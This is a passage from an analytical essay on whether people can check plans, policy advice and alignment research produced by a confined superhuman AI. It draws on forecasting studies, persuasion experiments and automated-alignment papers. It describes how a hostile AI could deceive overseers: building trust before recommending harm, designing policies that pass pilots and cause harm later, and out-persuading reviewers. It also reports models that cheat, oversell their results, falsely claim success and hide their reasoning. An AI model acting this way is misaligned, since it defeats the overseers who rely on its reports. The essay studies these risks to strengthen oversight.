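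If Christiano is right, the first premise fails, and people can ask for many modest plans instead of one enormous one. Each plan would be easier to check, but the series might still be hard to check, because modest plans can interact in ways that nobody notices while approving them one at a time. Yudkowsky replies that any measure weak enough to be safe will leave another developer free to destroy the world six months or a year later.

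This disagreement is mostly about politics and timing, and most strategic plans don't depend on it. The government with the gas shortage has a narrower goal than saving the world, so only the fourth and fifth premises matter for its plan. How far they hold depends on the kind of plan it requested.

### An air conditioner in the tenth century

In the extreme case, a reader can see the whole plan and still not understand why it would work. Writers on AI risk call an agent "strongly cognitively uncontainable" relative to an observer if it can find strategies that work through causes the observer can't yet model. Even an observer who knew the exact strategy wouldn't expect much from it until someone told him more facts about the world.

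The usual example is a man in the 10th century who wants to cool his house. He understands the problem and has some sensible ideas, such as building the house somewhere colder or running a stream through the living room. However clever he is, he won't think of an air conditioner, because he doesn't know how the pressure and temperature of a gas are related or that electricity can drive a compressor. If someone gave him a complete blueprint, he would see a metal box full of pipes and have no reason to expect cold air to come out of it.

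An agent can be uncontainable in this sense on one subject and not on another. No intelligence can surprise a competent player at tic-tac-toe. People understand chemistry well enough to be confident that no AI will turn lead into gold with ordinary reagents. Yudkowsky expects the worst surprises to involve human minds, which people understand poorly and which are prone to illusions, hypnosis and psychosis.

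But the definition covers only a reader who hasn't yet learned the background facts, and the AI can teach him those facts in steps that he can test. The man in the 10th century can push a tight plunger quickly into a closed tube and find that squeezed air gets hot enough to light tinder. He can wet his arm and feel it cool as the water dries. Then, with a suitable fluid and a good metalworker, he can build a small loop of pipe with a hand pump. The pump squeezes vapor on one side until it turns into liquid and gives off heat, and the liquid evaporates again on the other side and takes heat in. Electricity only replaces the hand pumping. Once he has felt the pipe get cold, he doesn't have to trust the AI about air conditioners.

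He still won't know everything he might want to. For decades, manufacturers filled refrigerators and air conditioners with chemicals called CFCs, which seemed ideal because they were neither poisonous nor flammable. In 1974 two chemists realized that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer. An AI could teach the man a dozen true facts that he could test himself, and leave out the harm to the ozone layer. He would learn that the machine cools the house, but not what else it does unless he or someone else thought to ask.

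This gap is serious, but it is manageable for physical engineering. People can build a small version, run it for a year, measure what comes out of it, and hire chemists who have never spoken to the AI to look for problems. Pipes and gases follow the same laws in the trial as they will in the real machine, whether or not anyone has published the plan. The trial isn't conclusive, because some problems appear only at full size or after many years, but it provides evidence that the AI can't argue away.

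Engineers don't have to predict everything, either. Water flowing fast through a pipe swirls in ways that no one can calculate in detail, but the right amount still comes out of the tap because the designer made sure that the swirls don't matter.

### Plans that depend on how people react

Teaching helps much less with the prediction that the hostile neighbor will back down by January. The AI could offer the ministers a theory of how leaders behave under pressure and support it with 50 historical episodes. Historians could confirm that all 50 happened as described. But the AI chose the episodes, and it may have passed over 50 others that ended in war. The ministers also can't run a small-scale test of how the neighbor's president will act over the next year. He will make this decision once, and he may make it differently if he finds out what they expect him to do.

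Some human reactions are easier to test. If the plan relies on households using less gas when the price rises, the government can raise the price for a few thousand of them and see whether they use less. One family may do something odd, but the average over thousands is fairly steady, and few families will change their behavior to spoil the government's strategy. Reactions are hardest to test when a plan depends on a few powerful people who know that someone is trying to influence them.

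Ministers can sometimes make a mixed plan easier to check by taking those predictions out. They might keep the floating terminal and the storage, and buy enough gas to last through the coldest winter on record with the pipeline shut. Engineers can check most of that plan, and it works about as well if the neighbor never backs down. But it costs far more than the AI's version, because the government pays for gas it may not need so that it doesn't have to rely on a forecast it can't test. Many other strategies involve the same tradeoff. A company can plan to survive a price war instead of betting that its rival won't start one, but it will have less money left to expand.

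Yudkowsky's examples of pivotal acts can't be tested the way an air conditioner can, even though they involve microscopic machines and so look like physical engineering. As he says in MIRI's list, nobody gets a thousand failed tries at burning all the chips, because other people will notice. A laboratory could test the machines, but not how armies and governments would respond when someone released them. His pessimism about checking seems justified for plans on that scale, even if the engineering is sound, though it seems excessive for a better battery.

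### A theorem about harmful programs

*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) proves that no general procedure can decide whether running a program will harm people. The proof builds on the halting problem, which no computer can solve in every case. The result does not rule out checking some programs.

The proof starts by assuming that a perfect harm detector exists. Given any program and its input, the detector always correctly determines whether running the program will harm people. For any program T, we can write a new program that first runs T in isolation, where it can't affect anyone, and then does something harmful. The new program harms people exactly when T stops, because if T runs forever, the new program never reaches the harmful step. We could therefore use the detector on the new program to find out whether T stops. Since this works for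 every T, the detector would solve the halting problem. That is impossible, so no such detector exists.

The proof is valid, but it only rules out a detector that is right about every possible program. People can still judge particular programs, and anyone who reads one that prints "good morning" and stops can see that it is harmless. A cautious checker can also reject whatever it doesn't understand, while the theorem's detector has to classify every program correctly. Such a checker would reject some good plans, but it wouldn't have to solve the halting problem.

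Alfonseca and colleagues themselves discuss a problem that shows how particular cases can be solved even when the general problem can't. Among very simple programs of a given size, the "busy beaver" is the one that writes the most marks before stopping. No general procedure can identify the busy beaver for every size. In 2016, researchers believed that about 40 programs with five internal states would run forever, but they still couldn't prove it. In 2024 an online group, many of them amateurs, settled all the remaining cases of that size and confirmed the answer with a computer-checked proof.

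Alfonseca and colleagues anticipate part of this reply. They accept that formal verification can prove some programs correct, and mention its use in train scheduling. But they argue that it works only for very restricted programs and inputs. People want a superintelligence to deal with epidemics, poverty and climate change, they say, and for that it would need the state of the world as its input.

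They are right that nobody is going to prove the gas plan harmless, but the obstacle is different from the one in their theorem. In the proof, everyone knows that the final step is harmful, and the only doubt is whether the program will reach it. The winter in the gas plan is certain to end, but the steps along the way might do harm, and whether they will would be just as hard to judge even if the halting problem were easy.

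### Judging ideas before and after execution

The best evidence on how well people judge plans comes from research proposals, which resemble strategies in some ways. A proposal has a goal and a series of steps, and experts routinely decide whether to fund one before anyone knows whether it will work.

In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) had 43 researchers each carry out an idea for a new way of prompting language models. Other experts had already scored these ideas as written proposals. Human experts had written 19 of the ideas, and an AI system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written 24. Each researcher received a random idea from a topic they had chosen and wasn't told whether a human or an AI had written it. They had three months and spent an average of 103 hours running the experiments and writing a short paper. They could change details such as which dataset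 to use, but not the central method. Then 58 expert reviewers, who also didn't know where the ideas came from, scored the finished projects from 1 to 10.

| | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 | 4.73 | 4.91 | 4.90 |
| Excitement | 5.65 | 3.90 | 4.40 | 4.48 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 | 4.83 | 4.78 |
| Overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | 4.60 | 3.97 |

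Before execution, the AI's ideas scored higher than the human ones on every measure. After execution they scored lower on every measure, although with only 43 projects these differences could easily be due to chance. The study does give good evidence that the AI ideas' scores fell further. Their effectiveness score dropped by almost two points, while the score for human ideas hardly moved.

In most cases, an idea's scores on paper also correlated only weakly with its scores after execution. Among the AI's ideas, those that had seemed more exciting on paper tended to be somewhat less exciting after execution.

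The reviewers' comments help explain why. Before execution, they often assumed that the method would work and asked whether it would be interesting if it did. One admitted that the outcome was "pretty hard to predict". Once they had results, they could see that a method barely improved on a simple alternative, or that it was very expensive to run. They also noticed faults that had been visible in the proposal, such as a missing comparison with earlier work. The AI often proposed large studies with human judges, which excited reviewers, but the researchers couldn't afford them and used automatic scoring instead in six projects. When Si and colleagues left those six out, the scores of the AI's ideas still fell significantly more than those of the human ideas.

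The study is limited because Claude 3.5 Sonnet is an old model and prompting experiments are very different from national strategy. But in several respects the reviewers had an easier job than a minister would. They were experts in a narrow field, they were judging projects of about a hundred hours' work, and the AI had no known reason to mislead them. They still overrated its proposals, and they learned this only because other people carried out the projects.

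Recent studies of planning and management face the same difficulty in scoring what an AI has written. *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026) combines automatic scoring with human judgment, on the grounds that managerial decisions lack objectively verifiable answers, but warns that human evaluation is expensive and has its own biases. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026), a separate AI scores each plan from the goal, the available tools and the plan itself. The researchers tell it to ignore what happened next because they want to know whether the plan was a good strategy when the agent wrote it.

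That distinction is sensible because luck can make a good plan fail or a bad one succeed, so even the outcome is an imperfect test of a plan. The tasks in that study take place in a simulated household, where researchers can run them repeatedly and average out the luck. A government can try its plan for the winter only once, and if the plan fails, it may never learn whether the cause was a bad plan or bad weather.

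Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026), in *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, tested whether people and AI models could predict which of 30 technology projects raising money on the crowdfunding website Kickstarter would succeed. They summarized each project in about 500 words. Before the fundraising closed, 346 people with managerial experience compared the projects in pairs. Three investors with business-school training ranked all 30, as did a range of AI models, using 870 comparisons each.

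On a scale where 0 is no better than guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking, the managers' combined ranking scored 0.19. The investors ranged from 0.04 to 0.45. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.74 and put about 79% of the pairs in the right order. The draft gives two figures for the best investor, 60% and 67%. Combining human and AI judgments did no better than using the best model alone.

The comparison between the best model and the best human is not conclusive, because it covers only 30 projects and three investors. The wider result shows that a written description can contain much information about what will happen, even if experienced managers fail to extract it. A second AI might therefore predict the consequences of a strategic plan better than a minister could, but the minister would need some reason to trust that AI.

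The models predicted how much money the public would give after seeing the campaigns, not whether the products would work or the companies would survive. The crowd's response to a pitch turned out to be fairly predictable, unlike the single decision of a president who knows he is under pressure. But ministers reading a plan are also an audience, and an AI that can predict which pitch will win over thousands of strangers may also be able to predict which plan the ministers will approve.

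## Policy advice: slow results, contested values and persuasive advisers

The government with the gas shortage would know by spring whether people had stayed warm. Ministers also want advice on whether to ban phones in schools, raise the retirement age or regulate a new industry, and these decisions usually lead to rules that stay in force for years. Such advice is hard to check for the same reasons as a strategic plan. Its results also arrive late and are hard to separate from the effects of other events, and people disagree about which results would be good.

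### A licensing rule for AI developers

Suppose a minister asks a confined AI how her country should regulate AI developers. The AI recommends requiring companies to get a license from a new agency before training any model with more than a certain amount of computing power. It supports this with several claims that need very different kinds of checking.

| What the AI claims | Kind of claim | What could test it |
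|---|---|---|
| Nine companies train models above the threshold | Fact | Company records and chip purchases, within weeks |
| The agency can hire enough qualified inspectors | Forecast | Advertising the first 20 jobs, within months |
| Few developers will move abroad | Forecast | Companies' decisions over several years |
| Serious accidents will become half as common | Forecast | Accident records over decades |
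| Fewer accidents are worth higher prices and less competition | Value judgement | No measurement can settle it |

The forecast about accidents matters most, and even a decade of experience would provide little evidence about it. Suppose serious accidents happen at random, on average once every five years without the rule and once every ten years with it. The chance of having none in the first ten years is then 37% if the rule works and 14% if it does nothing. A minister who started out undecided and then saw ten years without a serious accident should be only about 73% confident that the rule works.

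She also can't see what would have happened without the licensing rule. Accidents might have become rarer anyway because developers found better safety techniques. Officials could compare the country with a similar one that has no such rule, but developers sell the same models in both, so the rule may make the other country safer too.

Slow results can surprise even the people who know a policy best. The economist Chris Blattman, quoted on the website of the Social Science Prediction Platform, ran a ten-year follow-up of what he calls a "really successful" anti-violence program. He had asked experts to predict the results, and both their predictions and the results differed from what he expected.

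Whether fewer accidents are worth higher prices is a value judgement, so people who agree about every consequence of the rule can still disagree about it. Value judgements can be hard to spot because they may look like technical details. Suppose the rule costs $9 billion now and prevents $20 billion of damage 30 years from now. Economists usually reduce the value of a future benefit by a fixed percentage for each year of delay. The $20 billion is worth about $11 billion today at 2% a year but only about $6 billion at 4%, so the rule is worth its cost at the lower rate but not at the higher one. The choice of percentage depends partly on how fast the economy will grow, but also on how much people today owe to people in the future. An official could confirm all the arithmetic without noticing that the AI had made a moral judgement for her by choosing the percentage.

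The minister could ask for forecasts alone and do the weighing herself, which is how many civil servants already try to divide the work. That removes the AI's values from the final step. But the AI still chooses which consequences to forecast, and she can't weigh an effect on university researchers if the AI never mentions it.

### How well experts predict what a policy will do

A minister who can't wait for the results can ask experts what they expect. The psychologist Philip Tetlock ran the best-known test of how well experts predict political events. He collected about 29,000 predictions from 284 experts, according to *Forecasting tournaments* (2014). Collins explains in *Expert Political judgment* that participants typically rated the likelihood of three outcomes, such as a government losing, keeping or strengthening its position at the next election. The project ran for almost 20 years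 so that Tetlock could find out who had been right.

*Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, by Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, reports that experts in Tetlock's project struggled to outperform people from other fields. They also had trouble beating a simple projection from past rates when predicting changes of leader, changes of policy and economic indicators. Everyone's accuracy fell as the events got further in the future. The paper says the project didn't show that experts did no better than chimpanzees throwing darts, though people often summarize the results that way.

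Tetlock and colleagues also scored some predictions that experts had made in 1988 and 1997 about the following 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. The questions were about things that change slowly, to give the forecasters a fair chance. The samples were also small and the experts had answered in a hurry, so this is only modest evidence that some long-range political forecasts can be useful.

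Most of Tetlock's questions were about what would happen. A minister needs to know how the future would differ if she chose another policy, which is harder to find out. Researchers can measure that difference with large randomized experiments, because treatments are assigned at random, and can then compare the results with experts' predictions.

*Megastudies improve the impact of applied behavioural science*, by Milkman, Gromet and colleagues, reports an experiment on 61,293 members of an American gym chain. Thirty scientists designed 54 four-week programs to get members to exercise more, and forecasters failed to predict which programs would work best. *Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists* (Bowen, 2022) reanalyzes forecasts from this experiment and four other studies. The gym forecasters, 90 practitioners from behavioral science companies, had expected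 the average program to add 2.5 visits a week. It added about one visit every six weeks, so a prediction of no effect would have been much closer.

In 2021 the White House worked with Uber and Lyft to offer people free rides to vaccination sites, but nobody evaluated the program. Milkman, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Megastudy shows that reminders boost vaccination but adding free rides does not*, later tested a similar offer in a study of 3.66 million pharmacy customers who were due a COVID-19 booster. Some received text reminders, some received reminders with a free ride, and a control group received nothing. The researchers then asked 163 behavioral scientists with PhDs to predict the results. The scientists expected the free ride to work best of the eight messages tested, but it did no better than a plain reminder.

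| Experiment | Forecasters | Typical forecast | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gym programs | 90 practitioners | 2.5 extra visits a week | About 0.17 |
| Text messages about flu vaccines | 24 professors and graduate students | 4.5 more vaccinations per 100 people | 2.1 |
| 126 trials by two American "nudge units" | 237 behavioral scientists | 5.0 more people per 100 doing what the nudge encouraged | 1.6 |
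| Reminder with a free ride | 163 behavioral scientists | 6.6 more vaccinations per 100 people | 1.0 |

Economists did somewhat better on a task that Stefano DellaVigna and Devin Pope designed. Volunteers alternately pressed two keys for ten minutes under 18 sets of incentives. DellaVigna and Pope showed 213 academic economists the results for three of the sets, all involving simple payments or no payment, and asked them to predict the results for the other 15. Bowen found that drawing straight lines between the three known results predicted the rest about as well as the economists did. The economists expected a two-week delay in payment to lower the average score by 71 points, but the delay lowered it by only 25.

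Expert forecasts can still be useful despite these results. Someone who predicts exactly three times the true effect of every policy will make large errors but still rank the policies perfectly. *Forecasting Social Science* (DellaVigna and Vivalt, 2025) studied 53,298 forecasts for 100 research projects, 66 of which had results. Forecasters overestimated the effects on average, but their average forecast was still quite a good guide to which effects would be larger. Experts in a project's own field were no more accurate than other forecasters. More confident forecasters tended to be less accurate, so choosing the more confident of two advisers could mislead a minister.

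AI may be better at this. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, gave AI models the published plans for economics studies and asked them to predict results that came out after the models' training data ended. On 862 questions from 21 papers, GPT-6 Astra's median error was 0.053 standard deviations, a unit based on how much people ordinarily differ from one another. Using the average effect in the other papers as the forecast gave a median error of 0.082. The models also gave wider ranges for effects that turned out harder to predict.

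An honest AI could therefore tell ministers a lot about a text-message campaign or a cash grant. But Vivalt compared the models with simple benchmarks, not with experts answering the same questions. Nearly all of her studies were randomized trials, and a national licensing rule has no such trial to predict. The models also had no apparent reason to mislead her, so their accuracy is weak evidence of what a hostile AI would tell a minister.

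### When the adviser can change the reader's mind

A minister who can't test the AI's forecasts can still read its arguments and decide whether they convince her. This protects her less the more easily the AI can convince people of false claims.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with very good human persuaders in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. In the first of their four experiments, people in an online survey rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 15 minutes with an AI or a human trying to persuade them, and then rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters had chosen the topics, spent about eight paid hours researching them and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

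The debaters raised people's agreement by 8.3 points more than a conversation on an unrelated topic did. AI raised it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In the next experiment, 43 of the debaters practiced against the AI that had beaten them and studied what it would have written in their place. They improved by about one point, which could easily have been chance. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to messages as short and slow as the debaters', its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

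The AI's persuasive advantage seems to come from how much information it can provide. It made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation without limits and about 12 with them. Across the groups in the first two experiments, the number of claims predicted persuasion very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. This doesn't prove that the claims themselves persuaded people, because the limits also made the AI slower and briefer. People were clearly poor at noticing falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no relation to whether people felt that the persuader had lied or made things up.

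Five to ten months later, AI's influence on the people who answered again had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. But a minister may sign a bill within a week of reading the advice, before that influence has faded.

These experiments compared AI with expert persuaders, but the people they tried to persuade were paid survey participants with no staff and little at stake. A minister with a team of economists might resist much better. AI's lead over human persuaders was somewhat smaller among participants who already knew more about the issue, at 5.4 points instead of 7.0. This suggests that knowledge helps a little, though nobody in the study had a minister's responsibilities or the time to look anything up.

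A minister tests an AI's advice with her own judgement, which the AI's words directly influence. Suppose she finds 90% of good advice convincing and 30% of bad advice. If she starts out thinking that a recommendation is as likely to be bad as good, being convinced should raise her confidence that it is good to 75%. Now suppose a more persuasive adviser convinces her of 95% of good advice and 90% of bad. Being convinced should then leave her only about 51% confident, although it feels the same to her. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a reader's agreement is weaker evidence of good advice when the adviser is more persuasive.

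The same influence can affect the minister's values. In the experiments, 48% of people who initially opposed a proposal supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to humans, depending on the group. If the standard for good policy advice is that the minister still approves of the results in five years, an AI can meet it by giving her good advice or by changing what she approves of.

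### What people do with advice from AI

Persuasion experiments measure opinions, so they can't show whether people who take an AI's advice end up better off. *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial with small businesses that comes closer to showing this. The researchers gave a random half of 640 Kenyan entrepreneurs an adviser on WhatsApp, based on OpenAI's GPT-4, and tracked everyone's revenues and profits.

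The trial found no clear effect on average. But business owners who were doing well before the trial gained about 15% from the adviser, while those who were doing badly lost about 8%. Otis and colleagues found that both groups asked similar questions and received similar advice, but differed in which suggestions they followed and how they carried them out. Otis, Clarke and colleagues later wrote in *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest* (2026) that the weaker performers lacked the judgement to filter out generic or misleading advice.

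GPT-4 is now a very old model, and a current one would probably make fewer honest mistakes when advising a struggling shopkeeper. The trial is still a warning about advisers that are more able than their clients, because it shows how much the value of the same advice can depend on the client's ability to reject the bad parts. The entrepreneurs also had an advantage over ministers, since they could check their takings every week.

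Professional advisers can lose some of that ability when they use AI. In a 2023 experiment, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues asked management consultants to recommend which of a company's brands its chief executive should invest in. The researchers designed the problem so that GPT-4 would tend to get it wrong. Consultants who used GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer than those who didn't, even though the interview notes they were given contained what they needed.

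### How governments have reviewed AI advice

Governments already use AI for work that feeds into policy, and the review it gets varies a lot. Sweden's prime minister has consulted a chatbot, and so has Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary. In March 2025 New Scientist published Kyle's ChatGPT records, which it had obtained under freedom of information law. Kyle had asked why small businesses were slow to adopt AI and which podcasts he should appear on. His department said that this didn't replace advice from officials, which is a sensible arrangement as long as those officials would have noticed a bad answer.

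The British government reviewed a tool called Consult much more carefully. Consult sorts the public's responses to a proposed policy into themes. In 2025 officials tried it on more than 2,000 responses to a Scottish consultation about cosmetic procedures and found that its results were very similar to their own analysis. This is a good check, but it requires people who can do the work themselves, so it can't be used on advice that only a superintelligence could produce.

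Reviewers tend to catch errors like nonexistent references, as an Australian case illustrates. In 2025 the consulting firm Deloitte wrote a report for the Australian government on a system that penalizes unemployed people who miss their obligations. After the government published it, a university researcher noticed that some of the references didn't exist. Deloitte refunded part of its fee and issued a corrected version, in which it disclosed that it had used GPT-4o. The government said the recommendations hadn't changed.

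Those recommendations may have been good. But finding out whether a change to the welfare system will help people takes years, while a reader with a library catalog can find an invented reference in minutes. A hostile AI would presumably get its references right, so checking them wouldn't reveal whether its advice was bad.

### Ordinary trust, rival advisers and pilots

Defenders of AI advice can reply that ministers have never been able to verify most of what their advisers tell them. A finance minister can't rebuild the treasury's model of the economy, but she still has to set a budget. Refusing advice is also a decision, and it may turn out worse than following it. Vivalt says something similar about forecasts, that where no trial evidence exists, AI only has to improve on what people would have predicted without it.

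This is a strong reply if the AI is honest but fallible, because then the average quality of its advice is what matters. It is weaker if the AI may be hostile. Human advisers have different aims, make different mistakes and can lose their jobs. The treasury and the environment ministry are unlikely to be working together on a secret plan, but if both get their advice from the same AI, the flaws in their policies could be coordinated. A hostile AI could also give excellent advice on a hundred small matters and wait for an important decision before recommending something harmful.

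The minister can also consult rival advisers. Economists who distrust the licensing rule might discover that the threshold exempts a dangerous kind of model, and she may be able to confirm this once they explain it. This works well whenever the rival can find the flaw and make it understandable. If the AI is much more able than the economists, they may not find the flaw. Even if they do, the AI might give the minister 30 reasons to ignore them, and the elite debaters' results suggest that being human, expert and well prepared may not be enough to win her over. Each conversation in those experiments had only one persuader, though, so the results don't show what happens when two advisers argue against each other in front of the same reader. Limiting the AI's answers to the length and speed of its human critics' answers would at least remove the advantage that Hackenburg and colleagues measured.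 Another AI could act as the critic, if it isn't hostile too.

Pilots are the most convincing reply, because they replace the reader's judgement with a measurement. The trial of free rides to pharmacies found within 30 days what 163 experts had missed. Governments can pilot many policies, including school phone bans, cash grants and changes to official letters.

They could also pilot parts of the licensing rule. The new agency might start with companies that volunteer, and learn how long an application takes and whether inspectors understand what they are inspecting. But it would learn little about accidents, which are too rare, or about companies that want to avoid inspection, since those wouldn't volunteer.

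Even a policy that can be piloted may have different effects later. In the gym experiment, 45% of the programs clearly increased visits during the four weeks they ran, but only 8% had a measurable effect afterwards. That difference was unplanned, but a hostile adviser could deliberately recommend a policy that does well on everything the pilot measures and causes harm after it ends. Officials can make this harder by not telling the AI how long the pilot will last or what they will measure. But a pilot short enough to inform the minister's decision this year would still miss a harm that takes ten years to appear.

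## Alignment research: judging work whose failure may come too late to correct

Developers very much want alignment research, but relying on bad research could lead them to release a powerful AI that works against people and that nobody can switch off. They may then have no chance to correct the mistake, whereas a government can usually repeal a bad policy once the harm appears.

### An AI as good as the best human researchers

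Leike (2022), in *alignment mvp*, set out the approach that OpenAI's Superalignment team later adopted. An MVP, or minimum viable product, is the simplest version of a product that is good enough to use. Leike thought that people might never fully solve alignment by themselves, but might learn enough to build an AI sufficiently aligned to help with the rest.

Such an AI wouldn't have to be smarter than the best human experts, because it could work faster and try many things at once. A developer could then buy computing power to get research that now depends on a small number of people. The AI also wouldn't need the open internet or contact with the physical world, which makes it a natural candidate for confinement. Leike finds it much easier to tell whether an alignment idea is promising than to think of one, and he asked what the best of 100, or a million, ideas from a future model would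 look like.

If an AI produced a million bad ideas and reviewers mistook one in every 10,000 for a brilliant one, about 100 bad ideas would win their admiration. The reviewers would then need another test to separate those from the real discoveries.

Leike argued that if people can't recognize good alignment research even with help from AI, they won't recognize a good proposal from a human either. Doubts about people's ability to judge this research would then apply to all of it, whoever does it.

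The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), adopts the same goal, which he defines as building AI that can safely do all the thinking involved in alignment research at least as well as top human experts. He argues that building such an AI is no harder than aligning a superintelligence unaided, so anyone who could do the latter could also do the former. People who can't align a superintelligence themselves might still manage to build such an AI, and it might then help them align one. He also worries that AI may soon do much of the work of making AI more capable, and that if safety work still depends on slow, scarce humans, they may not finish it in time.

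### Three kinds of alignment research

Carlsmith sorts research by how people judge it, because he expects AI to be easiest to use where its work is easiest to judge.

| Kind of research | Example from alignment | How people judge it |
|---|---|---|
| Improving a measured number | Getting a model to flatter its users less often | Run the same test before and after |
| Normal science | Finding out why training on one bad habit causes others | Repeat the experiment and test what the explanation predicts |
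| Conceptual work | Arguing that a body of evidence makes an AI safe to release | Think about it and argue |

Research on making AI more capable benefits a lot from metrics, such as how well a model predicts the next word of a web page. Alignment researchers also have some metrics, including how often a model cheats on a task or gives in to a user who is wrong.

Carlsmith uses "normal science" to mean the sort of work that biologists and physicists do. One of his examples is the discovery that language models trained to write insecure code become misaligned in ways unrelated to code. In another, researchers penalized a model for expressing bad intentions in its written reasoning, and the model kept cheating but stopped writing about it. People have to interpret such results, but they can test an interpretation with another experiment. They can also inspect and alter any part of a model and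 run experiments at the speed of a computer, which neuroscientists cannot do with a brain. Carlsmith thinks people should be about as good at judging this work as they are at judging other sciences, where their record is strong.

Conceptual work is research that nobody can test, by experiment or formal proof, before someone has to rely on it. Einstein's theory of relativity was a great conceptual advance, but it doesn't count in this sense because physicists could check the mathematics and test its predictions. Carlsmith's examples include early arguments that advanced AI might be dangerous, attempts to define what an agent is, and overall strategies for making AI safe. People judge this work much as they judge philosophy or predictions about the distant future, where experts go on disagreeing for a very long time. Some of it becomes testable later. Researchers can now run experiments on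 whether an AI might pretend to be aligned, a question they could once only discuss.

One project can include all three kinds. Suppose a developer asks a confined AI how to stop its next model from lying. The AI returns a training method that cuts lying on a standard test from 20% of answers to 2%, a set of experiments that explain why, and an argument that the method will still work on a much more capable model. The developer can confirm the first claim in a day and the second in a few weeks. It can't confirm the third until it has built the more capable model, which is too late to help it decide whether to build that model.

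### From test results to a decision about release

In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the British government's AI Security Institute examine how a plan to automate alignment research could go wrong. People and an AI work together to align a slightly more capable successor. If they conclude that the successor is safe, it joins them in working on the next AI. The AIs do more of the research each time, until they are working on a superintelligence.

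The plan depends on the first AI not scheming, meaning that it isn't covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. Bowkis and colleagues assume that it isn't scheming. They also set aside research that everyone knows has failed, and focus on research that looks convincing but is wrong.

At each stage the researchers need an overall safety assessment, which combines many pieces of research into one estimate of how likely the new AI is to be safe. The estimate has to be accurate as well as reassuring. If a developer gave each of 100 AIs a 1% chance of scheming, about one should actually be scheming.

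A developer can't put an AI in a position to cause a catastrophe and wait to see whether it does. Researchers therefore rely on proxies, such as honesty tests, readings of the model's internal activity, and experiments on weaker models that they have taught to misbehave. Someone then has to judge how much these proxies reveal about situations where the AI could cause a catastrophe. For example, a model that tells the truth in 10,000 test conversations may still lie when more is at stake.

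Bowkis and colleagues call such a judgement a fuzzy task, one that has no clear criteria for success and on which competent experts may disagree. Proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment is a crisp task, because experts agree on what counts as success. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to supervise. For example, nobody can write an exact rule for whether a photograph shows a bus, but people rarely get it wrong. Fuzzy tasks are dangerous when people's judgement is also systematically flawed, so asking more people doesn't help.

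Science has often survived such flaws. Physicists in the 19th century widely believed that light traveled through a medium called the ether, and they gave up the idea only after Michelson and Morley's experiment in 1887 and Einstein's work in 1905. The mistake did little harm in the meantime, and physicists could keep experimenting until they corrected it. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment lacks a similarly safe way to learn from mistakes, because the first clear sign that a safety assessment was wrong might be the behavior of an AI that the developer has already released.

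Even work that looks well defined involves judgment calls. An AI that searches another model for dangerous behavior must choose which behaviors to look for, decide whether an odd reply is a warning sign, and select what to include in its summary. Each choice may be minor, but together they affect whether readers of the summary believe the search was thorough.

### Why an AI's errors may be harder to spot

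Human researchers also make mistakes, and reviewers would miss some of those mistakes through the same flawed judgement. Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons to expect an AI's mistakes to cause more trouble, even if the AI does not intend to deceive anyone.

Training can make the flaws in an AI's research harder to find. Suppose a developer rewards an AI for research that human reviewers rate highly. The reviewers nearly always notice arithmetic errors but seldom notice that a test covers only easy cases. Training will then remove most of the arithmetic errors and leave the unrepresentative tests. The reviewers will see cleaner papers and may trust them more, although the remaining errors are the ones they are worst at finding.

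An AI may also make mistakes that no human colleague would make. Bowkis and colleagues imagine one that writes a test for scheming and saves it in a file called "scheming_test.py". The model being tested can see the name and infer that it is being tested. This is easy to fix, but a reviewer might not think to check the file name. Models can also recognize who wrote a text from very slight clues, so the wording of a test could reveal that it is a test even if nobody can find anything wrong with it.

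The amount of work also makes it harder to check. A reviewer who gets 200 papers a week has less time for each, and the papers may be connected in ways that only someone who had read them all would notice. If AIs start inventing the metrics that other AIs then try to improve, a flaw in one metric would affect every study that used it.

Aligning a superintelligence may require arguments that people can't follow. An AI could teach a patient reader some of the background, just as it could teach a 10th-century man how air conditioning works. But that man could test the explanation by feeling a pipe get cold, whereas a developer has no small experiment to confirm that a superintelligence will stay aligned.

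Current models already produce misleading work without any sign of a long-term plan. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes systems that oversell their results, leave out problems and claim to have finished when they clearly haven't, mostly on larger and harder tasks. Bowkis and colleagues cite two tests that gave impossible coding tasks to models that newer ones have since replaced. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success 29% of the time. The testers could easily catch these falsehoods because they knew the tasks were impossible, but a developer reading a safety assessment doesn't have the answer in advance.

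We don't yet know whether AI research that has passed review contains more errors than human research. Bowkis and colleagues say only that it could. The AI has some advantages, since it can record every step, rerun every experiment and redo an analysis as often as anyone asks. Defenders of automation add that most of the small fuzzy decisions don't affect the conclusion, and that people can instruct the AI to avoid recurring errors. But such instructions help only with errors that someone has noticed.

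### Ten papers with one assumption in common

A safety assessment can be badly wrong even if every paper behind it is correct. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 50% chance that its new AI is scheming. An older AI writes ten papers, each describing a different test that a safe AI would always pass and a schemer would pass half the time. The new AI passes all ten tests.

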